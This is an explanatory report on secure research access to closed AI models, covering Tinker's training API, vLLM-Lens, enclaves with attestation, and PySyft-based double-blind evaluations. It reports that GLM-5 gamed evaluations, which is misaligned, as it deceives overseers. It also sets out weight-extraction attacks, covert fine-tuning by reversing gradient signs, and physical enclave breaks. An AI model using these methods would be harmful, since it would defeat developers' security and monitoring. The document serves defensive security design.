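The American AI company Thinking Machines launched Tinker in October 2025. Its early users included a Princeton team training models to prove theorems and a Stanford chemistry group. Older training services, such as OpenAI's, take a customer's examples and run an algorithm that the provider has written. Tinker breaks training into smaller steps, and the customer's own program decides how to combine them. Thinking Machines' *Tinker* lists four main calls:

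- "sample" generates text from the model.
- "forward_backward" runs the model on some text and calculates how to change the trainable weights to reduce the loss, a number that gets lower as the model gets closer to what the customer wants.
- "optim_step" makes the change.
- "save_state" stores the result so that training can resume later.

The trainable weights are a LoRA adapter, which stays on the server. As Thinking Machines' *Tinker Documentation* explains, the adapter replaces a weight matrix $W$ with

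$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ and $A$ are two much smaller matrices. For a $W$ with 268 million weights, an adapter at Tinker's default setting has about 1 million. Training never alters $W$ itself, so many customers can share one copy of the model.

Customers choose a loss by name. In late 2025 they had three options, one for imitating example texts and two for reinforcement learning, in which the customer's program scores the model's answers. According to Thinking Machines' *Loss Functions*, a customer using the imitation loss sends the tokens that the model should produce and a number for how much each token counts. The server returns the total loss and each token's log-probability (the logarithm of the probability the model gave it).

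### One training step, with the loss function at home

Researchers often want a loss that isn't on the list. Tinker lets them write one in Python without sending it to the server. Thinking Machines' *Custom Loss Functions* gives the example of a multiple-choice question about the capital of France, with a loss that considers only the four answer letters. One step of training goes like this:

1. The customer's computer sends the question as token numbers, along with the token numbers of the four letters.
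2. The server runs the model and returns four log-probabilities.
3. The customer's function rescales the four probabilities so that they add up to 1. Suppose they come to 20%, 50%, 20% and 10%, with Paris at 50%. The loss is then $-\ln 0.5$, or about 0.69.
4. The customer's computer calculates how sensitive the loss is to each log-probability, which gives 0.2, −0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, and sends these four numbers to the server.
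5. The server runs the model again, multiplies each log-probability by its number and adds up the results. It uses this sum as the loss when it calculates the gradient for the adapter.
6. The customer calls "optim_step" with a step size such as 0.0001, and the server updates the adapter.

The server can do this without the function because of the chain rule from calculus. If $L$ is the customer's loss, $\ell_i$ are the log-probabilities and $\theta$ stands for the adapter's weights, then

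$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \sum_i g_i\,\frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial \theta}, \qquad g_i = \frac{\partial L}{\partial \ell_i}$$

The customer supplies the $g_i$ and the server calculates the rest, so the gradient is exact. With the extra run, the step needs 1.5 times as much computation and takes up to three times as long.

The server only needs to receive token numbers, four sensitivities and a step size, and to return four log-probabilities. Thinking Machines' *TrainingClient*, the reference page for these calls, also mentions gradients among the results of "forward_backward". Anyone hosting a closed model should keep gradients on the server, because they can reveal weights as easily as activations can.

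Customers can also download their adapters. An adapter for a closed model is of little use without the model, although it contains some information about the gradients used to train it. None of the training calls lets customers set an adapter's values directly, so they couldn't hide the model's weights in it. A visitor using NNsight could hide weights when it allows arithmetic on parameters.

### The security case for Tinker

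Buck Shlegeris argued for this design in Redwood Research's *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control*, shortly after Tinker launched. He disclosed in the post that Redwood, an AI safety organisation, had early access to Tinker in exchange for bug reports and the use of its name in the announcement.

Shlegeris, writing about AI companies' own staff, guessed that 90% of the researchers who fine-tune models at leading companies do so with scripts that run on machines with access to the weights. Such a script can save a copy of the weights, and large files are so common in this work that a thief could move the copy out in pieces. Researchers can also run or retrain the model without leaving any record. With an interface like Tinker, the company's server does all the training and generates all the text, so the company can log both. Researchers also don't need to know the model's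 architecture.

He thinks that defending the interface's servers would be far easier than stopping people with access to the weights from misusing that access. That seems right, and the argument is even stronger for a host with 300 visitors it barely knows. A host wouldn't have to depend on Thinking Machines. Together AI's *API Reference* documents another server that accepts compatible calls and can also train all of a model's weights.

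But Tinker doesn't expose activations. A visitor could train a model to stop lying and measure whether it still lies, but couldn't see what had changed inside it.

### Reading and steering models with a trillion weights

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, released vLLM-Lens in April 2026 as an add-on for vLLM, a widely used program for running language models efficiently. *vLLM-lens* (Cooney, 2026) describes two main operations. One returns the residual stream at the layers the researcher lists. The other adds a vector to the stream, and the researcher chooses the layers, token positions and strength.

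These operations are enough for probes, steering, and activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about activations). To use an oracle, a researcher captures an activation from one run and adds it at a marked position in a second prompt, such as a question about whether the first text contained a lie.

vLLM gets much of its speed from processing tokens from many requests in one batch. vLLM-Lens therefore keeps track of which rows of the batch belong to which request, and reads or changes only those rows. It moves the captured activations to the computer's main memory, compresses them without losing any detail, and returns them with the model's answer.

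To test vLLM-Lens's speed, the developers ran 1,000 prompts through OPT-30B, an older open model from Meta, and saved one layer's residual stream for every token. vLLM-Lens was 8.1 times as fast as Hugging Face's Transformers library, 10.6 times as fast as the version of NNsight that uses vLLM, and 44.8 times as fast as TransformerLens, a popular interpretability library. Saving the activations made it only about 20% slower than vLLM alone.

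The comparison probably favours vLLM-Lens, because its developers ran the tests on the cluster where they had tuned it and mostly left the other tools on default settings. They also tested an unfinished version of NNsight, which was as fast as vLLM-Lens on one GPU but 1.9 times slower on four. Most of the speed therefore seems to come from vLLM, not from having a short list of operations. A host would choose a short list mainly for security.

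In a second test, the developers ran three lie-detection probes on 371 role-playing samples with five other models, four of them much larger than OPT-30B:

| Model | Weights | GPUs | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 2 | 1:58 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 120 billion | 4 | 1:56 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 16 | 3:22 |
| GLM-5 | 745 billion | 20 | 5:43 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 16 | 4:26 |

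The vLLM-Lens developers couldn't compare it with a direct competitor on models spread over several machines, because NNsight's vLLM version ran out of memory in that setup. Access to models this large matters because some behaviour may not appear in smaller ones. The developers cite Read and others, who found that GLM-5 gamed evaluations and that Kimi K2.5 could recognise them, but didn't find the same in smaller models.

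The developers acknowledge that vLLM-Lens supports a fairly small share of the possible techniques and works only with the residual stream. Researchers who want another kind of hook have to edit the source code, which Cooney expects to be easy for coding agents. A research group can do that on its own machines, but a visitor would have to ask the host.

### Before strangers could use it

vLLM-Lens is a research tool, not a security product, and a host would have to change several things before letting strangers use it.

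A request can contain steering vectors packed into bytes, which the server must unpack close to the weights. The host would need to check that the unpacking code accepts only numbers, since unpacking a format like pickle could run a program. A request can also name an adapter by its file path. A visitor could enter the path of someone else's adapter, or of any other file they wanted the server to open. It would be safer to give each visitor a list of names that refer only to their own adapters.

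Sharing batches is also riskier between strangers, because an indexing error of one row could leak a visitor's activations to someone else or steer the wrong experiment. The host could test for such errors by regularly running prompts with known activations alongside other work, or it could run each visitor's requests separately, which would be somewhat slower.

The host would also need accounts, logs and export limits, which a group working on its own machines can do without. vLLM is a large program built for speed, so visitors shouldn't be able to send requests to it directly. A small separate program could check each request against the list of operations and pass on only those in exactly the right form.

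### How much research would fit?

Shlegeris thought most research at AI companies could go through an interface like Tinker. His main exception was research on model internals, which he expected would still need access to the weights. Some commenters on his post thought this exception could be much smaller. One argued that researchers could do most work on the internals of leading models if they could save residual streams and add to them, even at a single layer. Another had seen the field move from complicated patching of attention heads to simple work on the residual stream.

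Others in the discussion objected that each new operation makes the interface more complicated, and that several harmless operations might together allow something dangerous. Generation would also be slow if the server had to wait for a visitor's computer to calculate each change to the activations. If each round trip took a tenth of a second, a 500-token answer would take at least 50 seconds longer.

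vLLM-Lens avoids the delay for ordinary steering, because the vector arrives with the request. The tool came out six months after the discussion and does almost exactly what the optimistic commenters had asked for, which supports their view. But the three-neuron experiment on Llama wouldn't run on it, because those neurons are inside the feed-forward part of a layer and not in the residual stream. Research that traces an answer through individual heads and neurons has the same problem. The commenters are probably right about most current work on the largest models, and Shlegeris about research that tries to explain how a model computes its answers. Researchers may also prefer the residual stream partly because the available tools make it easy to use, so current habits could understate the demand for other access.

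Some experiments also need more data than a host is likely to want to export. Goodfire's *interpretability infra at frontier scale* describes collecting 3 billion activations overnight from Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion weights, to train sparse autoencoders.

The host could instead run standard training programs for probes and autoencoders on its own machines, with visitors choosing only the data and settings. Visitors could also upload a finished probe as a plain list of numbers, which the host's code would apply to return one score per token. The host would run no visitor code and export very little, but researchers still couldn't develop a new kind of autoencoder.

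### Risks that a short list leaves

A short list of operations gives the host less code to defend, but that code can still have flaws. Tinker's requests describe each block of numbers by its contents, format and shape. If a request contained two numbers but gave the shape as 2,000, a server that didn't check for the mismatch might read past the end of the data and return whatever was next in memory.

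Visitors can also extract weights from the answers an interface is meant to return. When Carlini and colleagues recovered OpenAI's output matrices, they had to use biases to push other tokens into the top five before they could get their scores. Tinker returns the log-probability of any token the user names, and can do this for several tokens at the same position. If the host of a closed model offered this feature, the attack would be easier.

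vLLM-Lens's operations could also reveal weights when a visitor combines them. Adding a vector to the stream is as good as replacing the stream, because a visitor can first read the current activation and then add the difference between it and the one they want. Together, the two operations give the access that Zheng and colleagues' attack needs, so export limits and shared counts are still necessary with a fixed list.

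A visitor could also use permitted training calls to make a model misbehave without the host's monitoring detecting it, which is called covert malicious fine-tuning. Shlegeris considers it unclear whether anyone can reliably prevent or detect this. Tinker's method for custom losses may make detection harder, because the server never receives the loss function. For example, a training set of polite refusals looks harmless, but if the visitor reverses the signs of the sensitivities, the training makes refusals less likely. A host would have to check the sensitivities as well as the text. It could also test the trained model, because the adapter is on its server.

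### How the list grows

Users keep needing operations that aren't on the list, and the people who run these tools want to add them. Thinking Machines asks customers to report custom losses that others might find useful, so it can add them to the built-in list. By November 2026 its training calls also included a second method of updating weights, an export of trained weights for use in other programs, and custom losses that run on the server.

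Computing the loss on the server avoids the extra run of the model. How secure this is depends on which loss functions the server accepts. Letting visitors choose from a reviewed set would keep the list of operations fixed, but if they could submit their own functions, the host would be running their code again.

In April 2026 the developers of vLLM-Lens were working on an interface in the style of Garçon, Anthropic's internal tool, for people who wanted more flexibility. If the new interface, like Garçon, accepts arbitrary code, a closed host would have to leave it out.

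*vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar tool from IBM. Users choose layers and attention heads in a settings file, and built-in components capture the residual stream, add steering vectors, or capture attention queries and keys. Researchers can use the queries and keys to recalculate attention scores that fast kernels discard. One use is to detect hidden malicious instructions by checking how strongly selected heads attend to the original instructions. The project encourages users to write more components.

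Access to queries is useful, but combining it with access to the residual stream can expose model weights. The residual stream entering a layer is, apart from a fixed rescaling, the input to the query matrix, and the captured queries are the matrix's output. A visitor with enough of both could solve for the matrix. A host that approved each operation separately might easily miss this.

The number of pairs to check grows quickly. For $n$ operations it is

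$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

which gives 6 pairs for 4 operations, 190 for 20, and 23,436 for the 217 in NNsight's old list. Some attacks will need three or more operations, or the same one many times.

A list of operations becomes a programming language when visitors can pass one result to the next operation on the server, repeat steps, and make later steps depend on earlier results. The host can slow such programs down by returning each result to the visitor before accepting another request. This also lets the host count and inspect everything that passes between operations, but experiments with many steps would take much longer.

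### What closed models offer so far

In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues knew of no closed model, as of March 2026, whose provider let researchers see its internal states. They also knew of none since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, two early commercial models, that gave the probabilities of tokens chosen by the user. They concluded that closed models can't support research into a model's internal mechanisms. Their review might have missed private agreements with a few selected evaluators, but most researchers couldn't use those.

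Access to activations would not be enough to make closed models good research subjects. Michaelov and colleagues point out that providers change their models and retire old ones. They cite a test in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4's scores on recognising prime numbers changed by as much as 60% between versions within three months in 2023. A probe trained on one version might fail on the next, and nobody could repeat the original experiment once the provider retired that version.

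Commercial services also run the model with hidden instructions, filters and other programs, so researchers can't tell which part caused a result. A research host would need to keep fixed versions of the model available for years and let visitors run it without these additions. Neither would require giving visitors more access to the weights.

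## Pour Demain's enclave design: running research code in a sandbox

A host that wants to allow more than a short list of operations has to run visitors' own programs, which it can do in a sandbox. Pour Demain, a policy think tank in Brussels, has proposed a design for outside evaluations that uses enclaves, which hide a program's memory from the machine's operator. An enclave alone wouldn't stop a visitor's program from copying the weights, so the design also puts a controlled interface between the evaluator and the model.

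### From containers to separate machines

To open a file or use the network, a program has to make one of several hundred system calls to the operating-system kernel, the core program that controls the machine. Sandboxes differ mainly in how much of the machine the visitor's code shares with everything else on it.

A container shares the most with the host machine. The operating-system kernel limits which files, connections and processes the visitor's program can see, and caps its use of memory and processor time. But every container on the machine uses that same kernel, so a flaw in any system call may let the program escape.

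A system-call filter makes such an escape harder. The host lists the calls the program may make, and the operating-system kernel refuses all others. A program that only does arithmetic on data it already has needs very few. Python with PyTorch needs many more, and GPU work is especially hard to filter because most instructions to the GPU driver go through one general-purpose call. A standard Linux filter can check the type of instruction, but not the data in memory that the instruction points to. gVisor goes further by handling most system calls itself, so few reach the real kernel.

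A virtual machine has its own operating system. A visitor who takes it over controls only what is inside the virtual machine, and needs another flaw to get out, in the hypervisor, the software that divides up the physical machine. The French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, judges in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that virtual machines should adequately protect customers on shared hardware from one another.

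A visitor's code running on a separate machine shares no processor or memory with the model. The code can affect the model's server only by sending messages, so the host can concentrate on securing the program that reads them. A separate machine is the strongest of the four barriers and usually the most expensive, since it sits idle between uses.

A host can combine these barriers, for example by running a filtered container inside a virtual machine. But none of them protects the weights if the weights are on the same side as the visitor's code, as they are when a visitor's hook runs in the model's own process. The barrier then only makes it harder to get a stolen copy out.

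### How enclaves and attestation work

Unlike these sandboxes, which all protect the machine from the visitor's program, an enclave protects a program from the machine's operator. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains that the processor creates a new encryption key each time an enclave starts, uses it to encrypt everything the enclave keeps in memory, and destroys it when the enclave stops. No software, including the operator's, can read the key. Early enclaves covered part of one program, while newer ones, such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, cover a whole virtual machine. NVIDIA's H100 and H200 extend the protection to the GPU.

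A model's developer still needs to know that a distant machine really is running an enclave, and with which software. Attestation, a signed hardware report of exactly what is running, provides this:

1. As the enclave starts, each layer of software calculates a fingerprint of the next layer before starting it.
2. The chip signs the fingerprints with a key that the manufacturer has certified.
3. The developer checks the signature. The report must also contain a random number that the developer has just sent, so that nobody can reuse an old report.
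4. The developer compares the fingerprints with the ones the approved software should produce.
5. If they match, a key server sends the key for the encrypted weights straight into the enclave, as NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing for AI* describes.

A fingerprint is of little use unless somebody can connect it to readable code. Trask and colleagues therefore recommend reproducible builds, which let anyone compile the published source code and get the same fingerprint. The lowest layers, inside the processor, are closed, so everyone has to trust the manufacturer for those.

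Attestation also helps evaluators. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a prototype that loads a model, an auditor's code and test data into an enclave, runs the tests, and publishes signed results that users of the model can check. An evaluator can learn the weights' fingerprint from these results, but would also need a fingerprint from the developer's ordinary service to know that the public is using the same weights.

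### The visitor's code is inside the enclave too

Any program running in the same enclave as a model can read the decrypted weights if it can reach the model's memory, because the processor has to decrypt the weights to calculate with them. Trask and colleagues warn that untrusted code inside an enclave might copy all of a user's data out of it.

Attestation doesn't solve this problem. If a visitor's program contains a line that saves the weights to a file, the attestation report will correctly certify that this exact program is running. Somebody still has to read the program and decide whether to allow it.

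ANSSI lists four types of attacker: another customer on the same machine, a malicious administrator, someone with physical access to the hardware, and the manufacturer or its suppliers. A visiting researcher whose code the host has let into the enclave is none of these. For a host that runs its own machines, enclaves mainly help against its own staff, who are a real threat whether or not the host has visitors.

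A host that lets visitors' code into an enclave therefore needs a second boundary, between that code and the model. It could use two enclaves joined by a narrow channel. The research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists "constrained input/output channels" among the typical elements of confidential computing, the general term for work with enclaves. The chip doesn't supply those channels, so someone has to design and test them.

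Attestation is also awkward for research because it suits software that stays the same after launch. Researchers edit their experiments all day, and each edit to the attested software changes its fingerprint. *INTCC* (2026) proposes splitting the system into a controller and a runtime. Researchers enter new commands in the controller, which uses stand-ins for the sensitive data, much as early versions of NNsight used placeholders. The runtime holds the real data and does the calculations, and only its software needs to stay fixed. The runtime also tracks which values depend on sensitive data and releases them only through approved functions.

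Every activation depends on the weights, so the host of a closed model would have to approve a function for each thing researchers wanted to see. The weights' security would then depend largely on how carefully the host chose those functions.

### An interface between evaluator and model

Pour Demain's proposal develops the "de facto white-box" access that Tlaie and Farrell described in 2025. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, calls the new version "de facto glass-box" evaluation. This evaluation is meant to reveal what ordinary testing can miss, such as abilities a model hides or dangerous knowledge its developer has not fully removed.

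The proposal addresses developers' fear that deep access would expose their trade secrets, and its design combines three protections. Enclaves keep the operator of the machines from reading the model or the evaluator's tests. An "Evaluation Instrumentation Interface" gives evaluators measurements of the model's internals without the weights. Controls on outgoing data limit how much an evaluator could extract through those measurements. These controls are necessary because an evaluator can calculate weights from permitted results, as the attacks on linear layers show.

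*Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) lists four functions of the interface: capturing activations, steering, expert-routing analysis and input gradients. vLLM-Lens also offers the first two.

Expert routing applies to models that use only some of their weights for each token. GLM-5, an open Chinese model, has 744 billion weights but uses about 40 billion at a time, according to Hugging Face's *GLM-5*. Many of its layers contain a set of feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a small router chooses a few of them for each token. If a developer says it has removed a model's knowledge of nerve agents, an evaluator could check whether questions about them still go to the same experts. The result would be suggestive but not conclusive, since an expert can handle many unrelated subjects.

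Routing choices also take up very little space. If a router picks 8 of 256 experts, the number of possible choices is

$$\binom{256}{8} \approx 4.1 \times 10^{14}$$

so each choice carries at most about 49 bits, or six bytes. One token's residual stream at one layer of Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 33,000 bytes. A host should return only the choices, however, and not the scores behind them. The router usually calculates its scores with a linear layer, so a visitor who had both the exact scores and the residual stream could solve for the router's weights.

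Input gradients measure how much a small change in each input token's vector would affect the model's output. An evaluator could use them to find which words in a prompt triggered a suspicious answer. Because an input gradient passes back through the whole model, it mixes the effects of many layers and is much harder to use for stealing the weights than a gradient at a single linear layer. A million input gradients might still be harmful, especially if the visitor could also steer the model.

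The proposal describes three ways to deploy the system, which distribute trust differently so that as many developers as possible might take part. If the developer owns the machines, the weights stay in-house, and the evaluator has to rely on the enclave to keep the test questions secret. If the machines are in someone else's facility, the developer has to rely on the enclave to protect the weights.

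*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* concludes that the enclaves are ready for production, but that the interface is a "concrete design" that somebody still has to build and test. It recommends starting with a small pilot facility. The interface matters more for the risk from visitors, because it would separate them from the weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes a similar gap across the field between the secure auditing systems that are possible and those that exist.

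ANSSI is also less confident about enclaves. It found that they lack security certifications and are very difficult to use securely, and that there was no mature software for connecting attestation to the release of keys. A company with a strong security team could probably set this up, but most university groups couldn't do it alone.

### GLM-5.1 on eight GPUs

Pour Demain has tested part of the design on GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion weights. The test ran vLLM-Lens in an enclave with eight H200 GPUs and demonstrated a layer of access controls. McCann-Sayles and Verma, who published an account of the test in June 2026, work for Tinfoil, which provided the enclave platform.

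They report that the enclave slowed the model by 33–38% with vLLM-Lens attached, compared with 5–7% for ordinary use. Most of the difference comes from an optimization called CUDA Graphs. The main processor normally sends the GPU hundreds of separate instructions to generate each token. With CUDA Graphs, vLLM records the sequence once, and the GPU can then replay it for each new token after a single instruction.

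vLLM-Lens can't use such a recording. Its hooks are pieces of Python that run on the main processor as the model reaches each layer, and a replay on the GPU skips them. vLLM-Lens therefore switches CUDA Graphs off, and the main processor goes back to sending every instruction separately. In an enclave, the connection between the two processors is encrypted, which adds a small delay to each exchange, although the GPU itself calculates at nearly full speed. One delay per token hardly matters, but hundreds add up.

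Tinfoil's timings separate the effect of the hooks from the effect of CUDA Graphs:

| Setup | Without enclave | With enclave | Slowdown from enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM with CUDA Graphs | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% |
| vLLM without CUDA Graphs | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% |
| vLLM-Lens without CUDA Graphs | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% |

The slowdown is already 33.1% in the second row, which has no hooks. These timings appear to come from a model other than GLM-5.1, because McCann-Sayles and Verma give GLM-5.1's figures separately, as 6.7% with CUDA Graphs and 33.4% with vLLM-Lens.

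The percentages understate how much slower researchers' runs would be than normal service, because each row compares two runs with the same settings. The fastest setup in the table takes 0.445 seconds, while vLLM-Lens in an enclave takes 2.168 seconds, nearly five times as long. Most of this increase comes from switching off CUDA Graphs, which slows runs even without an enclave. The slowdown should be smaller for experiments that process long texts or many prompts at once, since the GPU then does more work per instruction. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) measured less than 1% extra delay from an enclave on an H100, using a model with 32 billion weights and inputs of about 8,000 tokens.

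McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest switching off CUDA Graphs only for the layers with hooks, but leave this for future work. Visitors' own Python could not be part of the CUDA Graphs recording, so a host might avoid the problem entirely by offering a fixed list of operations instead. Copying a layer's activations or adding a vector takes only a few GPU instructions, which could be recorded.

In November 2026, OpenMined's *Enabling Better AI Audits with Privacy‑Enhancing Technologies* announced new measurements of 5–7% extra time on a model with 744 billion weights. That matches the earlier figure for ordinary use, so the hooks haven't necessarily become faster. The same event, which OpenMined and Pour Demain held in Brussels, included a proposal for a European pilot.

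The test is good evidence that enclaves are fast enough for research on very large models. It is much weaker evidence that they prevent theft, because GLM-5.1's weights are public and nobody had a reason to steal them. It also covered only part of the interface, because vLLM is built for running models and doesn't calculate input gradients. Pour Demain or a partner would still have to add input gradients and then have skilled attackers try to extract weights through the whole interface.

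### Physical attacks on the hardware

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that broke enclaves by attaching equipment to a server's memory. One of them, Battering RAM, used a circuit board costing about $50, placed between the processor and a memory module. The board behaved normally while the server started, then redirected some memory addresses so that the attacker could read or replace protected data. The attack worked against Intel's older SGX enclaves and AMD's SEV-SNP.

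The other two attacks, WireTap and TEE.fail, recorded the encrypted data on its way to memory. The processors always encrypted the same data at the same address in the same way, so the researchers could recognise repeated values and work out secret keys. WireTap targeted SGX on servers with older memory. TEE.fail extended the method to newer DDR5 memory and to Intel's TDX, with equipment costing less than $1,000.

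TEE.fail is especially worrying for model developers because it exposed the keys that sign attestation reports. With such a key, a thief could make an unprotected computer look like a genuine enclave. The developer's key server would then send that computer the decryption key for the weights, and the thief could decrypt the model without attacking the machine that normally runs it.

Intel and AMD replied that these products are not meant to protect against physical attacks. NVIDIA, whose GPU attestation TEE.fail had also undermined, said physical security could reduce the risk. ANSSI also notes that manufacturers exclude physical attacks from what they protect against, even though sellers often present enclaves as being as safe as one's own computer. It advises anyone who fears a targeted attack by a cloud provider to choose a provider they trust or use their own guarded hardware.

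A remote visitor can't attach a circuit board to the host's server, so these attacks hardly change the risk from visitors. They matter much more if the weights are in another organisation's data centre, where a technician might have an hour alone with the machine. Attestation reports identify the processor, so the developer can limit the danger by releasing its key only to particular chips and controlling who can open those servers. If the developer owns the hardware, its staff could attack the enclave to read the evaluators' secret tests.

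### A second room for visitors' code

A host can also give visitors a lot of freedom without putting their code in the same enclave as the model. In a two-room layout, the model's server stays in one room and runs only the host's software. It sends activations to a machine in a second room, which has no internet connection and no weights. Visitors can run any code on that machine, including their own GPU kernels, but anything they want to take out must pass a check first.

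This isolates visitors' code more strongly than giving each visitor a separate GPU, because the code and the model no longer share a computer. The main connection carries activations into the visitors' room, and a narrow return path carries requests, such as a prompt, a list of layers or a steering vector. A small program on the model's side checks that each request contains only numbers and text in the permitted form.

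The layout suits work that needs a lot of data. A host would be reluctant to send 16 terabytes of activations from Llama 3.1 405B over the internet, but a 100-gigabit connection within the building could transfer them in about 22 minutes. Visitors could then train any kind of sparse autoencoder, including designs unfamiliar to the host, and debug their code on the real data.

The results are often much smaller than the data. A simple probe for this model has 16,384 weights and takes up about 33 kilobytes, but a large autoencoder with 131,072 features has about 4.3 billion weights and takes up 8.6 gigabytes, about 1% of the size of the model. A thief could hide a lot of stolen data in a file that big, so the host might let visitors keep using the autoencoder in the second room but not take it away.

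A thief would have to get past two barriers. They might recover a layer's weights by sending carefully chosen vectors to the model, and a fast local connection would make this easier than it is over the internet. But the copy would be on an offline machine, and the thief would still have to get it past the exit check. The host should be careful about giving visitors remote access to the second room, even if they can only see its screen. A program could display the stolen weights as coloured dots, and ordinary high-definition video at 30 frames per second contains up to 187 megabytes of data per second before compression. Having visitors travel to the facility, or submit their code and wait for the results, would be safer, though both would slow their work.

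Much of the research that changes activations would also work. For activation patching, the visitor can prepare the replacement numbers in advance and send them with the prompt. Gradients can cross between the rooms as they do in Tinker's custom losses. The visitor's code calculates how sensitive its score is to each activation, and the model's server carries the calculation back through the layers.

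In some experiments, the visitor's code has to decide what to change while the model is running. For example, a visitor might want to steer the model only when a new kind of probe detects deception. The server would then have to pause at the chosen layer, send the activations to the sandbox and wait for a reply. If each exchange takes up to a millisecond, a 500-token answer takes up to half a second longer, plus the time the visitor's code needs. Doing this at all 126 layers of Llama 3.1 405B would add up to about a minute.

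That delay is tolerable for a few prompts but not for a test with 100,000. Large experiments of this kind need code inside the forward pass, as do kernels that combine the visitor's calculation with a multiplication by the weights. Research on the weights themselves, such as comparing what different neurons write to the residual stream, can't use the second room unless the host sends weights there. For these experiments, the visitor's code has to run beside the weights, and the host needs to know before the code starts what it does.

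## OpenMined and OpenSAFELY: code approved before it runs, results checked before they leave

A host can find out what a visitor's program does by reading it before running it. Shevlane suggested an arrangement in 2022 that would allow this. An outside researcher sends the developer a tool for interpretability analysis, the developer runs it on the private model, and only the results go back. The host then has two chances to stop a theft, when the code arrives and when the results leave.

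OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, has built a system in which people approve researchers' code before it runs. OpenSAFELY, a platform for research on English health records, runs the code automatically and relies more on trained staff to check the results.

### How both sides approve code in PySyft

OpenMined's PySyft is an open-source Python framework for running one organisation's code on another's private data or model. Trask and colleagues describe how a model's developer and an outside evaluator can use it with an enclave:

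1. One side starts the enclave and pays for it. Its only extra power is that it can switch the enclave off.
2. Both sides check the attestation report.
3. If their programs have to fit together closely, each side can upload a mock version of its model or test set, with the right format but invented contents. The other side writes its code against the mock.
4. Each side uploads its real code and data.
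5. Each side reads the other's code and approves or rejects it. Nothing runs until both have approved.
6. The enclave runs the code and sends the results to one or both sides, as they agreed beforehand.

Either side may have trade secrets in its code, so a companion tool, syft-restrict, lets each side hide parts of its code. The tool certifies that the hidden parts call only functions on an allow-list, such as one that adds two tensors, and that none of these functions can send data over the network.

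This reassures an evaluator who worries that the developer's hidden code might copy the test questions. It would do much less for the host of a closed model, because a thief could take the weights out in the results without using the network. For example, a hidden function that only adds tensors could add the weights to the results. The host would have to read visitors' code in full or strictly limit the output.

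Academic visitors would probably accept a full reading of their code, but auditors might not. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) points out that evaluators have reason to hide their methods as well as their questions, since a developer who knows how a test works can build a model to pass it. An auditor looking for deception might want a neutral third party to read the code rather than the developer.

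### Half an hour to approve a test on GPT-2

In 2024 OpenMined tried PySyft with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). According to *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's private models and five rows of the biology dataset CAMEL-bio stood in for the institute's confidential tests, so neither organisation put anything secret at risk. Each organisation ran its own PySyft server, and the two servers sent the model and the data to an enclave on Microsoft's cloud.

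The code ran the model on the five rows and returned the output. The trial included no research on the model's internals, although the evaluator could see GPT-2's whole architecture. OpenMined listed hiding the architecture as future work and mentioned NNsight as a possible way to do it.

Everyone joined the same call to write and approve the computation together, run it and get the results, which took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that was machine time. Participants said the process showed them too much technical detail, and they wanted something as simple as the padlock icon in a web browser.

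The two organisations agreed in only twenty-seven minutes, but the code was simple, everybody was available at once, and a mistake would have exposed only a model that was already public. Reviewers protecting private weights would surely read the code more slowly.

### The double-blind evaluation of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite

In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a test with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a model whose weights really are secret. The model ran on a single H100 in an enclave on Google's cloud. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes the test as double-blind because Google couldn't see the evaluators' prompts and the evaluators couldn't see the weights.

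According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, two organisations evaluated the model separately. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) went first, using unreleased prompts from MLCommons, a group that develops AI benchmarks. The prompts covered dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and no model had processed them before. AVERI's staff decrypted the answers and judged them. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then used its own private prompts to test for content that would be harmful in Singapore.

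Neither evaluator had access to the model's internals. The evaluation used only prompts and text outputs, so it provides little evidence of how well PySyft would protect weights from a visitor's hooks. Trask and colleagues write that some evaluators get direct access to weights for work such as probing and steering, but that these are mostly people with close ties to the developer, such as its employees.

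The project didn't fully follow its rule that each side should be able to check the other's code. Google's software for running Gemini contains proprietary parts, and replacing them with open-source ones would have taken too much engineering, so the evaluators couldn't inspect all of the code and the allow-list couldn't cover all of it. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report, so the promise that Google couldn't see the prompts depended partly on trusting Google. Five willing partners had to make this exception for one model and a simple task, so a host with hundreds of visitors should expect frequent requests for exceptions.

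Trask and colleagues name legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck, ahead of the hardware. They don't say how long either took or how many people worked on them, though their report has 30 authors from five organisations. They hope that future evaluations will need almost no human effort. That seems achievable for standard tests, because one approval can cover many runs of the same code, but less so for visiting researchers, who would keep changing their code.

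### Dummy records and public code at OpenSAFELY

OpenSAFELY lets researchers study family doctors' records in England without seeing any patient's record. The Bennett Institute at the University of Oxford leads the software's development, and NHS England, the health service, decides which projects to allow. By spring 2026, researchers at 30 organisations had used it for over 200 projects.

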